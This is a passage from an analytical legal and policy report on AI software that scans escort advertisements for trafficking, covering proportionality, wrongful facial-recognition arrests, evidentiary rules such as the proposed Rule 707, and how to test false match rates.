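These moves followed closures and identity checks, which sex workers notice immediately, but a police program that reads pages may not affect behaviour until people learn about it. Once they do, the choice of indicators could matter a great deal. One participant explained that listing a second name makes violent clients less likely to book, because they assume someone else will be there. If the software flags two names as suspicious, a sex worker who wants to avoid the police has a reason to work alone.

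The outcome of a flag also depends on who receives it. In *Police understanding and application of the concept of vulnerability*, Dawson, Jones and colleagues surveyed all four Welsh forces and found varied understandings of both sex work and vulnerability, and problems in training. The same report could therefore lead to an offer of help or an enforcement visit. According to openDemocracy's *Sex workers need the police to do better, not more*, few researchers have seriously studied why police keep using methods that hurt the people they claim to help.

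Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people who build, use or govern anti-trafficking AI, including some who work in law enforcement. One, who investigates online and dark-web activity, argued that where people are being exploited "they have no right to privacy". Another, who builds tools for police and border agencies, thought a system became much riskier when it moved from linking data to identifying individuals, and accepted limits on investigations for the sake of human rights. A third had nothing to add when asked whether demographic indicators could lead to profiling by race or nationality. The researchers did not observe anyone using the tools, so the interviews show how people justify their choices but not how often those choices harm anyone.

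### Text messages to advertised numbers

Some charities have tried to reach victims without involving the police. Bhalerao and colleagues studied a platform that scrapes phone numbers from escort advertisements so that outreach groups can message many of them at once. They interviewed six of its developers, 17 people from 14 outreach organisations, and 24 current or former workers in the sex industry. Most of the organisations used the platform, and the workers included people who had received outreach and people who wanted it.

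Volunteers at one organisation took two hours to contact 25 people by hand, and perhaps one replied. With the platform, they could contact hundreds in moments. But only about 5% of recipients replied, and that figure includes refusals. If an organisation messaged 1,000 numbers, about 950 would not answer, and nobody would know whether those people were uninterested, frightened, or no longer using that phone.

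A message from an outreach group can expose the person who receives it. One worker recalled women at massage parlours who believed their boyfriends would kill them if they found out about the work. The groups could not tell whether a trafficker was reading their messages. Some groups sent a Bible verse or an offer of prayer, which recipients found suspicious, and some kept writing for months. Recipients also worried that the messages came from the police.

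A few workers would have welcomed an offer of support, and some asked the interviewers where to find it. They mostly wanted money, health care, legal help or counselling, while the developers wanted to help people leave the sex trade. All the organisations had more success when people contacted them first, for example through a hotline. Bhalerao and colleagues conclude that for adults the benefits do not justify the harm. They suggest that organisations advertise their services on the escort sites, so that anyone who wants help can ask for it.

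The team began by looking for ways to improve such messaging. It came to oppose arresting adult sex workers before it analysed the interviews, and this may have influenced how it read them. It interviewed no minors and recruited in English in North America. Still, Niki had a similar experience in Canada, where she helped with a pilot that used AI to send sex workers information about support services. The pilot led to one trafficking case, and most of the people she contacted were upset by the intrusion.

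### Survivors disagree too

Both sides of this debate appeal to survivors, who do not all want the same thing. Some who spoke to the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner had no control over their own advertisements. A woman in that position may never see a hotline number, which is a strong argument for searching advertisements without waiting for victims to ask for help.

The two trafficking survivors in Brown's study disagreed about whether software could help with this. Niki thought the number of advertisements one person posted, and how much the prices varied, might be useful signs. But she would use them only to check on someone, not to send police on so little information. Shirley Ann (also a pseudonym) thought none of the indicators would work. She had reported her trafficker and found the interviews traumatic. When he died before the trial, an officer told her "Congratulations". She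 would not go to the police again.

In *Ask before you Build*, Nair, Lefebvre and colleagues (2025) describe how their Montreal-based team set out to detect trafficking in escort advertisements but dropped detection after working with survivor-led organisations. They had learned that some survivors do not want to press charges and that some fear the justice system more than their traffickers. The team decided instead to build a tool for preserving evidence, with survivors on its advisory board. Such a tool gives a victim more control, but it cannot help someone who does not know it exists or whose trafficker holds her phone.

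### The four steps

Lawyers divide proportionality into four questions, usually called legitimate aim, suitability, necessity and balance. In *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury* (2013), the UK Supreme Court considered, in that order, whether a measure's aim is important enough to justify limiting a right, whether the measure is rationally connected to that aim, whether a less intrusive measure could be used without unacceptably compromising the aim, and whether the harm to people's rights outweighs the benefit. American constitutional law has no general test of this kind, but an American police force can still use the four questions to decide whether to adopt a tool.

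Trafficking is serious enough for its investigation to be a legitimate aim, but a force also needs to state its purpose in writing, as specifically as data protection law already requires. The usual way to evade this requirement is to cite trafficked children as the justification and then write "exploitation and associated criminality" in the policy. That wording would also cover the investigator who enters phone numbers connected with gangs and drugs, and an immigration officer looking for people to deport.

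Suitability means that the tool helps to achieve the aim. Courts usually require only that a measure contribute, so a handful of confirmed cases might be enough. A police force spending public money should want better evidence. It could introduce the software in some districts before others and use checked case files to compare how many people in each got out of exploitation. Forces and suppliers often count users, searches or "assisted" investigations instead. These numbers show that officers like the tool but are poor evidence that it finds people.

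Necessity requires comparing scanning with realistic alternatives, including specialist officers whom sex workers trust, hotlines, and reports from clients and websites. Almost any software looks necessary if the only alternative considered is officers reading millions of pages by hand. UWE Bristol's *Dedicated liaison roles ‘instrumental’ for police forces to build trust* reports that only 3.5% of reported cases of violence against sex workers in Gwent, in Wales, led to a conviction, which would be three of the 86 reports the researchers examined. They recommend a dedicated liaison officer. A force with that record can hardly claim that it has to scan because victims stay silent, since it has not shown what would happen if people who spoke up got results.

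One of Brown's participants described a client who saw an advertisement in which a young woman wrote that somebody had kidnapped her. He asked the participant whether it was real. It was, and the woman was eventually freed, but the participant said that police took eight hours to come and take her report. Brown points out that the software in the study would probably not have flagged the advertisement, because "help" and "kidnapped" were not among the suspicious words. A faster police response would have been less intrusive than the software and more effective.

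The last step of the test weighs a measure's benefits against its harms. Under the Supreme Court's wording, the importance of the aim counts only to the extent that the measure will contribute to achieving it. If software helps five additional victims, the benefit is the help those five receive, however many thousands of others remain captive. The harm includes a small intrusion for everyone in the archive and a much larger one for anyone whom police wrongly visit, arrest or expose. The usual mistake is to weigh the horror of trafficking as a whole against one sex worker's brief loss of privacy. To weigh the actual benefits and harms, a police force has to record what happened to the people it contacted, including those it had no reason to suspect.

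### Three searches in an invented country

The numbers below are illustrative. Suppose that 50,000 people appear in a country's escort advertisements and that 500 of them, or 1%, are victims of trafficking.

| | One missing child | One known suspect | Every escort advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People searched | 4,000 each time | Four found through a phone number; 50,000 if police also search by style | 50,000, every month |
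| True leads | 18 from 100 searches | Three women | 450 in the first month |
| False leads | 40 from 100 searches | One woman; about 50 more people from a style search | 2,475 in the first month |
| Less intrusive alternatives | The child's known phone numbers and account names | The suspect's own phone and bank records | Liaison officers, hotlines, reports from clients and websites |
| What happens to people flagged | An analyst compares photographs before anyone makes contact | Detectives approach them as possible victims or witnesses | Analysts clear most; police or support workers visit hundreds who are not victims |

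When police search for a missing child, they compare her face only with people whose advertisements first appeared after she vanished. The software finds 90% of the missing children who are in those advertisements and wrongly matches one in 10,000 of the other people. If one in five missing children is in the advertisements, 100 searches would find 18 children and wrongly match 40 people. If police searched the entire archive each time, they would wrongly match about 500.

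Most matches are therefore wrong even in a targeted search. These errors are tolerable because an analyst can check each match against the child's other photographs and known scars or tattoos without disturbing anyone. Such searches already happen. In Thorn's *Tech collaboration to fight child sexual exploitation*, a director at NCMEC describes staff entering details of missing children they believe traffickers are exploiting, and receiving alerts about victims police have already identified.

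A search like this satisfies all four steps fairly easily if police try the child's phone numbers first and delete the comparisons that do not match. It becomes harder to defend if the alerts continue after she has been found and has turned 18, or if the force keeps everyone's faces permanently on the grounds that another child might go missing.

Suppose a victim gives police a known suspect's phone number, and it appears in advertisements for four women. Three worked for him, and the fourth had the number before he did. Police have a specific reason to look at all four, and the suspect's phone and bank records may soon show which of them he controlled. Taking those records intrudes more on him but spares people who have nothing to do with the case.

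Following the links too far brings strangers into the investigation. If each of the four women shares a phone number or photograph with four new people, the next step adds 16 people and, at the same rate, the one after that adds 64. By then detectives are reading about people whose only connection to the suspect is that they are linked to someone who is linked to someone who shared his phone number. A style search of all 50,000 people with a false match rate of 0.1% would wrongly add about 50 more. Tracing is proportionate for the first step and perhaps the second, if someone must give a reason before each extension.

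Continuous scanning is different because it starts without a victim or a suspect. With the invented classifier that finds 90% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, the first month produces 450 true flags and 2,475 false ones, and misses 50 victims. The program then scans everyone again each month. If its mistakes were independent from month to month, it would wrongly flag 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%, of these other people at least once in a year, which is about 22,750 people. In practice the number would be lower, because people keep using the same phrases and the program would tend to flag the same people repeatedly, some of them every month.

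Suppose that analysts then check the first month's flags, keeping 80% of the true ones and dismissing 80% of the false ones. That leaves 360 victims and 495 other people for police or support workers to visit. If one victim in five accepts help, the visits help 72 people and disturb about seven non-victims for each person helped. Some of the 72 would have got help anyway, so the real ratio is worse.

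The result also depends on the base rate. If it were 5%, the same program and analysts would lead to visits to 1,800 victims and 475 other people. If one victim in five still accepted help, 360 people would be helped, with only 1.3 wrong visits for each. Much of the argument about scanning therefore depends on a base rate that nobody has measured.

Proportionality also depends on who makes the visits. Seven mistaken visits by a support worker who leaves a card and never returns might be acceptable if they get one person out of captivity. The same visits are much harder to justify when made by officers who can arrest a woman, report her to the immigration authorities or tell her landlord, and they would probably make the next victim less willing to talk.

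On present evidence, continuous scanning does not pass the proportionality test. It may be suitable in the weak legal sense, because it will find some of the people it is meant to find. But no police force has shown that cheaper and less intrusive methods would fail, or published what happened to the people it wrongly approached. A short trial in which support workers make the visits could change this assessment.

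### Whether to scan at all

Supporters of scanning reply that targeted searches miss the victims who most need help. A search for a missing child begins with a report that she is missing, and tracing begins with a named suspect. Neither reaches an adult whose family believes she is working abroad, or a child nobody has missed. Spotlight's chief executive, Kristin Boorse, told NCMEC that "these are the missing kids people aren't looking for". Unseen (2023), a British report on the advertising websites, cites the National Crime Agency's assessment that they are almost certainly the most significant enabler of commercial sexual exploitation in the UK.

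This is a serious argument, and anyone who rejects scanning has to accept that some captives will remain undiscovered. The investigator in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study suggested that exploitation cancels privacy, but that does not follow. In the invented country, 49,500 of the 50,000 people searched are not victims, and the investigator's argument does not justify taking away their privacy.

Some campaigners would reject that description of the 49,500. Nordic Model Now's *Hubris and hypocrisy* (2023) ridicules the idea that websites promoting the sale of sex could reduce sexual exploitation, and proposes that people stop promoting them. If everyone in the advertisements is exploited, hardly any flag is false, but a program that sorts the advertisements then serves little purpose, and the dispute is about whether the websites should exist. Survivors may reasonably believe that everyone in the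 advertisements is exploited, but police cannot treat that belief as the legal definition of trafficking.

Those who would allow only targeted searches, like the developer in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study who accepted limits on identifying individuals, can point to a practical advantage besides privacy, which is that a supervisor can later check a specific reason for a search. If an officer looks up Mia because a victim gave police her phone number, the supervisor can confirm that the victim did so. When the reason is a score of 0.8, the supervisor can confirm only that the software produced it.

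The most sceptical position is that, where selling sex is a crime, no such tool is safe for the people whose advertisements it searches. Eight of Brown's participants thought that nobody should have the software. Under such laws, an advertisement wrongly flagged for trafficking still gives police evidence of an offence, so the mistake is not harmless. Even police who sincerely want to find traffickers may find it easier to arrest the woman selling sex.

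Where sex work is legal, this problem is smaller but remains. Buying and selling sex are legal in England and Wales, but keeping a brothel is an offence, and two women who share a flat for safety can break that law. Software that looks for shared phones and several names tends to pick out these women. A migrant without the right to work is also at risk, whatever the law on prostitution.

The objection is less convincing against a search for one missing child. Most people would accept some risk to strangers to find her, and police can keep that risk low by discarding everything except likely matches. For broader searches, the strength of the objection depends on whether a promise not to use the results against sex workers can be trusted. One organisation in Do-Ngoc and Carmel's study keeps its victim-assistance data separate and does not share them with police. A police force cannot keep information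 from itself, and a new chief constable can withdraw a predecessor's policy. Bhalerao and colleagues warn that even a charity may have to hand over its database if subpoenaed. Sex workers would have more reason to trust the promise if legislation barred police, prosecutors and immigration officials from using the results against the people in the advertisements.

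## From a lead to an arrest and a trial

Suppose police lawfully collected Mia's advertisement and a style search matched it to advertisements posted from an account in a man's name. The match can justify investigating him further. American law requires more evidence as a case moves from demanding records to convicting someone, but the match does not become stronger evidence along the way.

### What each stage requires

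Police need no particular level of suspicion to reread saved pages or search their own records. To stop the man in public, they need reasonable suspicion based on specific facts. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), an anonymous caller told police that a young man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop was carrying a gun. Officers searched him and found one. The Supreme Court ruled the search unlawful because the tip had to be reliable about the crime. Apart from the accusation itself, the caller had only described someone any passer-by could see. A style match has the same weakness, because even a correct match only identifies a person and gives no reason to think that he coerced anyone.

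| Stage | Usual test in the United States | What the match can contribute | What police should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening an inquiry | No fixed standard | Enough to start | A check of the saved pages by an analyst |
| Grand jury subpoena for account records | A reasonable possibility that the records are relevant | Usually enough | A note of how many other accounts matched |
| Search warrant | Probable cause to expect evidence of a crime in that place | One fact among several | Payments or logins that connect him to the account, and signs of coercion |
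| Arrest | Probable cause that he committed a crime | Very little | Evidence of what he did, from messages, money or witnesses |
| Charge | Probable cause; federal prosecutors should also expect to win with admissible evidence | Very little | Evidence for every element of the offence |
| Trial | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | At most, some support on who wrote the text | Evidence that would convict without the match |

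The Supreme Court has refused to express probable cause as a percentage, but the 1.8% chance from the earlier search through 50,000 advertisers is not a "fair probability" in any ordinary sense. If independent evidence has narrowed the candidates to 20 people, the same match can reasonably count towards probable cause that the man wrote the advertisement. The officer still needs separate facts that point to trafficking.

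### Payment records, devices and testimony

Other evidence corroborates a match only if it could have contradicted the match. An officer who reads the two advertisements and agrees that they sound alike does not corroborate the match, because the officer is relying on the same similarity that produced it.

If the website's operator answers a subpoena, the billing records may connect a posting to a card, an email address or a cryptocurrency wallet. Investigators can sometimes trace a payment without the operator's help. In 2017 Rebecca Portnoff and colleagues linked Backpage advertisements to Bitcoin transactions by comparing the time and price of each posting with the public record of payments. That method could link an advertisement to the wrong transaction if two customers paid the same price at about the same time.

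A phone or laptop can be stronger evidence, because it may hold the draft text, the original photographs and the login for the site. Detectives still have to find out who used it, since a trafficker may keep a victim's phone and a victim may post from the trafficker's. Messages in which he sets her prices or threatens her over a missed booking are especially valuable, because they can help show both who wrote the advertisements and whether she was coerced.

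Mia's account is usually the best evidence of whether she was free to stop. An officer already convinced by a high score may take whatever she says as confirmation, so the interviewer should ask open questions. If she says that nobody controls her, she may be frightened or telling the truth. The file should record her answer either way.

Detectives should look just as hard for evidence that would clear the man, such as his location when the account was active, a second person with the password, or an earlier copy of the same text on a stranger's page.

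### When a lead became an arrest

Police also describe facial-recognition results as leads, but several mistaken arrests show that this label can offer little protection. In October 2018, someone stole watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Michigan State Police searched a database using a poor still from the shop's security video, and the software returned 243 candidates. An old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams ranked ninth. An analyst judged him the best match and sent Detroit police a report marked as an investigative lead only and not probable cause for an arrest.

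A detective then put Williams's picture in a line-up of six photographs and showed it to a security contractor, who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams. Police used the match and her choice to obtain a warrant, and in January 2020 they arrested him at home in front of his wife and young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours. When he held the still beside his own face, an officer conceded that the computer must have got it wrong.

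The line-up added little independent evidence to the facial-recognition match. The software had searched a huge database for people who resembled the thief, so someone it found was likely to stand out to anyone comparing six photographs with the video. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and agreed that its officers would not arrest anyone solely on a facial-recognition result, or on a line-up that directly followed one. They now need independent evidence linking a person to the crime before they hold such a line-up.

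Nobody keeps an official count of wrongful arrests that follow facial-recognition matches. The Washington Post had found eight by January 2025. It also reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after matches without independent evidence against them. At least two more wrongful arrests have come to light since, which brings the total to at least ten. The true number is probably higher, because many defendants never learn that police used the software. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a facial-recognition match and a line-up in which a woman identified him as the man who had exposed himself to her. He was about eight inches taller than the man she had described, and his phone's location put him miles away. Later that year Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent about five months in jail over bank fraud in Fargo, North Dakota, until her bank records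 showed that she had been in Tennessee.

The phone and bank records that cleared these two people existed before police arrested them. A rule that a match is "only a lead" does little to prevent wrongful arrests if officers do not have to look for such records before making an arrest. In an advertisement case, the equivalent of the Detroit line-up would be a detective showing the man's messages to a colleague, telling her what the software found, and recording her agreement as corroboration.

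### Cybercheck

Prosecutors have also used software results directly as trial evidence. Cybercheck is a product of Global Intelligence, a Canadian company founded by Adam Mosher. The company said Cybercheck used machine learning to search public data for a person's "cyber profile" and could show that the person's devices had been near a crime scene at a particular time. Prosecutors in several states offered Cybercheck reports, including in murder cases.

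The main doubt was where such data could have come from. An expert told WIRED that it was "highly suspicious and questionable" to claim such accuracy from open-source data alone without more validation and transparency. Critics also said that open sources do not normally show whether a device connected to a particular Wi-Fi network, and the company's reply did not address this. According to NBC News, a New York judge excluded Cybercheck evidence in 2023 because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. That year, an Ohio judge also blocked an analysis after Mosher refused to disclose how the software worked.

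An employee defended Cybercheck to WIRED, saying that analysts manually reproduced its findings and that cases went ahead only on evidence that agencies had gathered and verified themselves. If so, prosecutors did not need to show a jury a Cybercheck report, because they could have presented the verified evidence. It is unclear whether any prosecutor still offers the reports as of late 2026.

The judges were able to exclude Cybercheck because prosecutors openly relied on it. But police who use a tool to find a suspect and then build the case from other evidence may never mention the tool.

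### How undisclosed use blocks a challenge

In October 2024 the Washington Post reported on records of more than 1,000 investigations that had used facial recognition. Officers often left the software out of their reports and wrote that they had identified someone "through investigative means". In an advertisement case, police could similarly write "open-source research". A defence lawyer reading that would see the six linked advertisements but would not learn that the software also returned forty others, or that the man's account was seventh on the list.

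In principle, American prosecutors must disclose evidence that is favourable to the defendant and important to the outcome, under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). Federal procedural rules also let the defence inspect test results and other items material to preparing its case. A list of other plausible writers could be favourable evidence. But the prosecutor usually decides what falls under these rules, and may not know that a detective ran the search.

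Two appeals courts reached opposite results on whether defendants could obtain information about facial recognition searches. In *Lynch v. State* (2018), a Florida man convicted of selling $50 worth of crack cocaine asked for the other photographs that the software had returned. The court refused because he could not show that they would have changed the outcome, which is hard to do without seeing them. In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey court required prosecutors to give a robbery defendant information on the software's design and error rates, any changes to the searched image, the other candidates and the analyst's qualifications. *Arteaga* is the better model for authorship searches because the list of near matches is often the best evidence of how common a writing style is.

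Secrecy also weakens the check on warrants. A defendant can challenge a warrant if the officer deliberately or recklessly left out facts that would have defeated probable cause, such as 50 expected false matches, but must first make a substantial showing that this happened. The rules on what a jury may hear protect only defendants who reach trial, and most plead guilty. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not disclose before a plea material that could be used to discredit witnesses.

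### Proving where an advertisement came from

A prosecutor who offers a scraped advertisement may want to prove that a website displayed it on a particular date, or that the defendant posted it. The first is fairly easy to prove. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the prosecutor says it is. Someone from the company that copied the page can explain how its scraping program works, or a qualified person can certify the copy in writing.

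Proof that the page existed does not prove who made it. In *United States v. Vayner* (2014), prosecutors showed jurors a printed page from a Russian social network with the defendant's name, photograph and personal details. A federal appeals court overturned the conviction because prosecutors had not shown that he created or controlled the page. In *United States v. Browne* (2016), another appeals court held that Facebook's certificate could not establish who had written the messages sent from an account. Prosecutors had proved authorship in other ways, including testimony from people who had met the defendant after exchanging messages with the account. Mia's face and telephone number in an advertisement likewise do not, by themselves, prove that she created or controlled it.

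The archived copy may also be the only one left, so anyone arguing that a page is fake has to examine how the supplier stored it. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a draft rule for evidence that a party says was fabricated with generative AI. The challenger would need some evidence of fabrication, and the other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. Suggested grounds for a challenge include missing metadata, gaps in custody and the absence of the original file. A supplier that keeps only a screenshot and a date would leave prosecutors poorly prepared for such a challenge. The draft has not taken effect, and deepfake challenges appear to be uncommon in federal courts. Only 15 of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey in early 2026 said that a party in their court had challenged a recording or photograph as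 a deepfake.

### Expert opinions about style

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts. The judge must find it more likely than not that the testimony will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts, comes from reliable methods and reflects a reliable application of them to the case. Judges often use five factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993): whether the method can be tested and has been, whether other scientists have reviewed it, its error rate, the standards that control its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Some states, including New York, mainly ask whether the field generally accepts the method.

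A style model meets the first two factors more easily than the rest. Saxena and colleagues published their models and tested them on advertisements held back from training, but a court cannot get the false match rate from their ranking scores, and the field has no agreed protocol for choosing reference texts.

American judges have mostly seen authorship evidence from human readers. In *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000), prosecutors in New Jersey wanted an FBI agent, James Fitzgerald, to testify that the defendant had written anonymous threats. The trial judge let him point out similarities between the texts but barred him from saying who the author was. The judge noted that the field had no known error rate and no recognised standards.

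Courts may also leave the comparison to the jury. *United States v. Clifford* (1983), another case about threatening letters, allowed jurors to compare the writing style themselves without an expert. The two decisions suggest that judges are more comfortable admitting evidence of similarities than opinions on authorship. But jurors who hear that both writers use rows of question marks will draw a conclusion anyway, without learning how many other advertisers do the same. A calibrated likelihood ratio would account for how common the habit is. The court in *Van Wyk* was right to exclude the opinion on authorship, but the list of similarities also needed a typicality study.

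Writing style matters less as proof when prosecutors have other evidence. In 2011 an Illinois jury convicted Christopher Coleman of murdering his wife and two sons. A linguist had described similarities between his writing and threats against the family, but investigators had also traced threatening emails to Coleman's laptop, so the case did not depend on whether his punctuation was unusual.

A prosecutor may call an expert to present the work of someone else, such as an analyst at the software company. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), the Supreme Court limited this practice because the defendant has a right to confront the person whose statements the jury hears. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, notes that most lower courts seem to think *Smith* also bars the expert from relying on an absent analyst's report, though the question is still open. The safest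 course is to call the analyst who ran the comparison.

Prosecutors should not present risk scores to the jury as evidence of trafficking. American courts have long been wary of prosecutors who use "drug courier profiles" to prove guilt, because many innocent people fit them. Many advertisements unconnected to trafficking likewise contain flagged phrases such as "new in town."

### The unfinished Rule 707

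Rule 702 applies to expert testimony, but it is less clear what happens when a detective with no technical training reads the software's answer from a screen. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces law professor Jeffrey Bellin's warning that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. In Mia's case, the officer might testify that Traffic Jam "identified" the man as her trafficker.

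The committee that advises the federal judiciary on evidence proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap. It would have applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the May 2025 vote to publish the proposal was eight to one, with the Department of Justice against. The public could comment from August 2025 until February 2026.

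The Justice Department objected that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. Trial lawyers worried that the rule would also catch routine material such as location data and surveillance footage. Other critics feared that it would make experts unaffordable for poorer parties, or would encourage the use of AI evidence without any expert. The Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth rejected that last criticism, saying in a comment quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* that "the status quo already allows this". The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

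The advisory committee met on 7 May 2026 and decided not to move the rule forward. It rewrote the text to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine output. The new version would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result, unless there was other convincing proof, such as validation tests showing a low error rate. It would also require advance notice to the other side. This version would probably cover a style match or a risk score, but probably not a search that finds the same phone number on two pages, since describing that search takes no expertise.

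The advisory committee had already chosen to hold the rule back when the Standing Committee, the senior body that supervises the rules, met in June 2026, although some accounts date the setback to that month. The September report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure (2026) lists Rule 707 only as a matter under "continued consideration".

The autumn meeting in Boston on 15 October 2026 opened with a panel on deepfakes that included speakers from OpenAI and Meta. The meeting does not appear to have produced a decision on Rule 707. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that the proposal could not take effect for more than three years, even if the committee revives it.

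Defence lawyers do not have to wait for it. They can object that the detective is giving an expert opinion without being an expert, since Rule 701 already bars ordinary witnesses from giving opinions based on specialised knowledge. In *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, Bellin proposes using the hearsay rule instead. Furman's committee thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

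### A Dutch court

Dutch criminal courts have no juries. Professional judges choose which lawful evidence to use and how much weight to give it, within a few limits. For example, one witness's statement is not enough for a conviction. Dutch courts hold no separate hearing like the one an American judge holds under *Daubert*, so a style comparison would probably reach the judges who decide the case.

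Dutch judges cannot simply accept expert evidence if the defence objects. In 1998 the Dutch Supreme Court considered a conviction that relied partly on an orthopaedic shoemaker's conclusion, based on wear marks, that the accused had worn certain shoes. The defence disputed his ability to determine this. The Supreme Court held that the lower court should have examined whether a shoemaker's expertise extended to such identification, what method he had used, why he considered it reliable, and whether he could apply it competently. Those questions resemble the *Daubert* factors, but they help judges weigh the evidence, and the defence has to raise the challenge.

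Dutch judges also explain their verdicts in writing, so an appeal court can see whether a style match was decisive or merely consistent with bank records and testimony. An American jury usually gives no reasons, so much more depends on whether the trial judge admits the match as evidence.

Dutch and other European courts must respect the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. In *Yüksel Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023), Turkish courts had convicted a teacher of belonging to a terrorist organisation, mainly because intelligence data indicated that he had used an encrypted messaging app. They did not give him the raw data or respond adequately to his request for an independent examination of it. The European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair. It accepted that a state may sometimes have good reasons to withhold such data, but held that the defence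 must then have some other real opportunity to challenge the evidence. By analogy, a prosecutor who relies heavily on an authorship match could not give the defence only a similarity score, without any access to the texts, the candidate list or the test results.

### Questions for the lawyer and the judge

The explanatory note to the revised Rule 707 has no legal force, but several of its tests would expose a weak match. The questions below draw on those tests and on the sources of error specific to advertisements.

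- Did any software help police to find this defendant, and at what point did he become a suspect?
- How many advertisers did the program search, how many did it return, and where did the defendant rank?
- Who labelled the advertisements that trained the model, and do they resemble those in this case in website, date, language and length?
- Has anyone independent of the supplier measured the false match rate on advertisements by different people who share a template or a first language?
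- Can a defence expert run the same version of the program on the same data and get the same result?
- Which records did the supplier delete, and can it still produce the original files?
- Could an agency, a copyist, a shared phone or an AI writing assistant explain the likeness?
- Which evidence against the defendant would remain if the match were wrong?

The last question is often the most useful to a judge. If the answer is a line-up, an officer's impression of the texts, or a confession obtained by telling the man that the computer had identified him, almost nothing would remain.

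If the answers justify hearing an expert, the testimony should give the strength of the support for each explanation and leave the author's identity to the court. The following statement uses invented figures:

> I compared the six advertisements in exhibit 4 with the messages in exhibit 9, which both sides accept as one person's work. The features I found are about 40 times more probable if the same person wrote both sets of texts than if another advertiser on the same website wrote the advertisements. I call this moderate support for a common author. When I tested the method on 2,000 pairs of texts by different advertisers on that website, this ratio was 40 or higher for 22 pairs. I cannot say how probable it is that any particular person wrote the advertisements, because that also depends on evidence I did not examine. My comparison cannot detect dictation, copying or threats, and it has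 no bearing on whether trafficking took place.

In cross-examination, a lawyer may ask the expert to turn "40 times" into a 98% chance that the defendant is the author. The expert should decline, because that figure would be right only if the other evidence had already made it as likely as not that he was the author, and the judge or jury must decide whether it had.

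## Testing, supervising and stopping a system in use

A court examines one match at a time, often months after police have acted on it, and most matches never reach a court. A police force that wants to catch mistakes earlier needs its own controls. Each control also needs a visible sign of failure, so that people can notice if it stops working.

### A written purpose and a local test

As well as recording the software's purpose, the force should list what officers may not use it for, such as immigration enforcement, prosecuting people for selling sex, and unrelated inquiries. Without these limits, officers can end up using a tool bought to find trafficked children for general searches. If supervisors have not questioned a single search in six months, probably nobody is enforcing the exclusions.

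The next step is a test on recent advertisements from the sites the force will search. The Maastricht scores cannot replace this test because they come from Backpage advertisements that are now about ten years old. The testers need pairs of advertisements that they know come from the same advertiser and pairs that they know come from different advertisers. Shared phone numbers are too unreliable to establish either. Phones and laptops from closed cases could supply the matching pairs, and sex workers who agree to help, through an organisation they trust, could supply the non-matching ones. Some of the non-matching pairs should come from advertisers who share a template or a first language, since the software is most likely to confuse them. The force can also count how often each advertiser appears among the top ten results for somebody else's text, as Alipoormolabashi and colleagues did for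 bloggers and Reddit users.

Test results go out of date, so the force should test again when there is a new model from the supplier, a new website or a sudden jump in the number of matches per search.

### How many pairs are enough

Suppose the software compares n independent pairs of advertisements by different advertisers and wrongly matches none of them. If the true false match rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is:

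(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1% and n at 299, this comes to just under 5%. A system with a false match rate of 1% or more would therefore pass less than one time in 20, so about 300 clean pairs support a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. As an approximation, n clean pairs support a rate below 3/n.

| False match rate to rule out | Pairs needed with no errors | Different advertisers needed | Pairs needed if one is wrong | False matches at that rate among 50,000 advertisers |
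|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 300 | 600 | about 475 | 500 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 6,000 | about 4,750 | 50 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 60,000 | about 47,500 | 5 |

The number of advertisers matters because pairs that reuse the same people are not independent. A tester could make 3,003 pairs from only 78 advertisements by comparing each with all the others, but one unusual writer would then affect 77 of the results.

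Shared templates cause a similar problem even when every pair involves new people. If the template's layout misleads the software once, it will probably do so again, so ten pairs that share a template tell the tester less than ten unrelated pairs. Statisticians estimate the loss with this formula:

effective number of pairs = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

Here m is the number of pairs in each group and r, between 0 and 1, measures how closely results within a group agree. With 3,000 pairs in groups of ten and r at 0.5, the effective number of pairs is about 545. A test that found no false matches would then support a false match rate below about 0.55%, rather than 0.1%.

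A random sample can also miss the problem. If one advertiser in five uses a certain template, only about 12 of 300 random pairs will consist of two users of that template. Software that wrongly matches 10% of those pairs, and no others, has about a 30% chance of passing the test without an error. The force should therefore test template users separately, with enough pairs to support a claim about that group.

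Few police forces could recruit 6,000 advertisers whose identities they can confirm. The rest should not claim a rate of 0.1%, and should compare style only after other evidence has reduced the number of candidates.

Missed victims are even harder to count. In the invented example, the flagging program left 100 victims among 94,150 unflagged advertisements. Police would have to investigate roughly 3,000 of these, picked at random, for a 95% chance of finding even one victim, and that would be a large intrusion. A better test is to run the program on old advertisements from closed cases with confirmed victims and count how many it flags.

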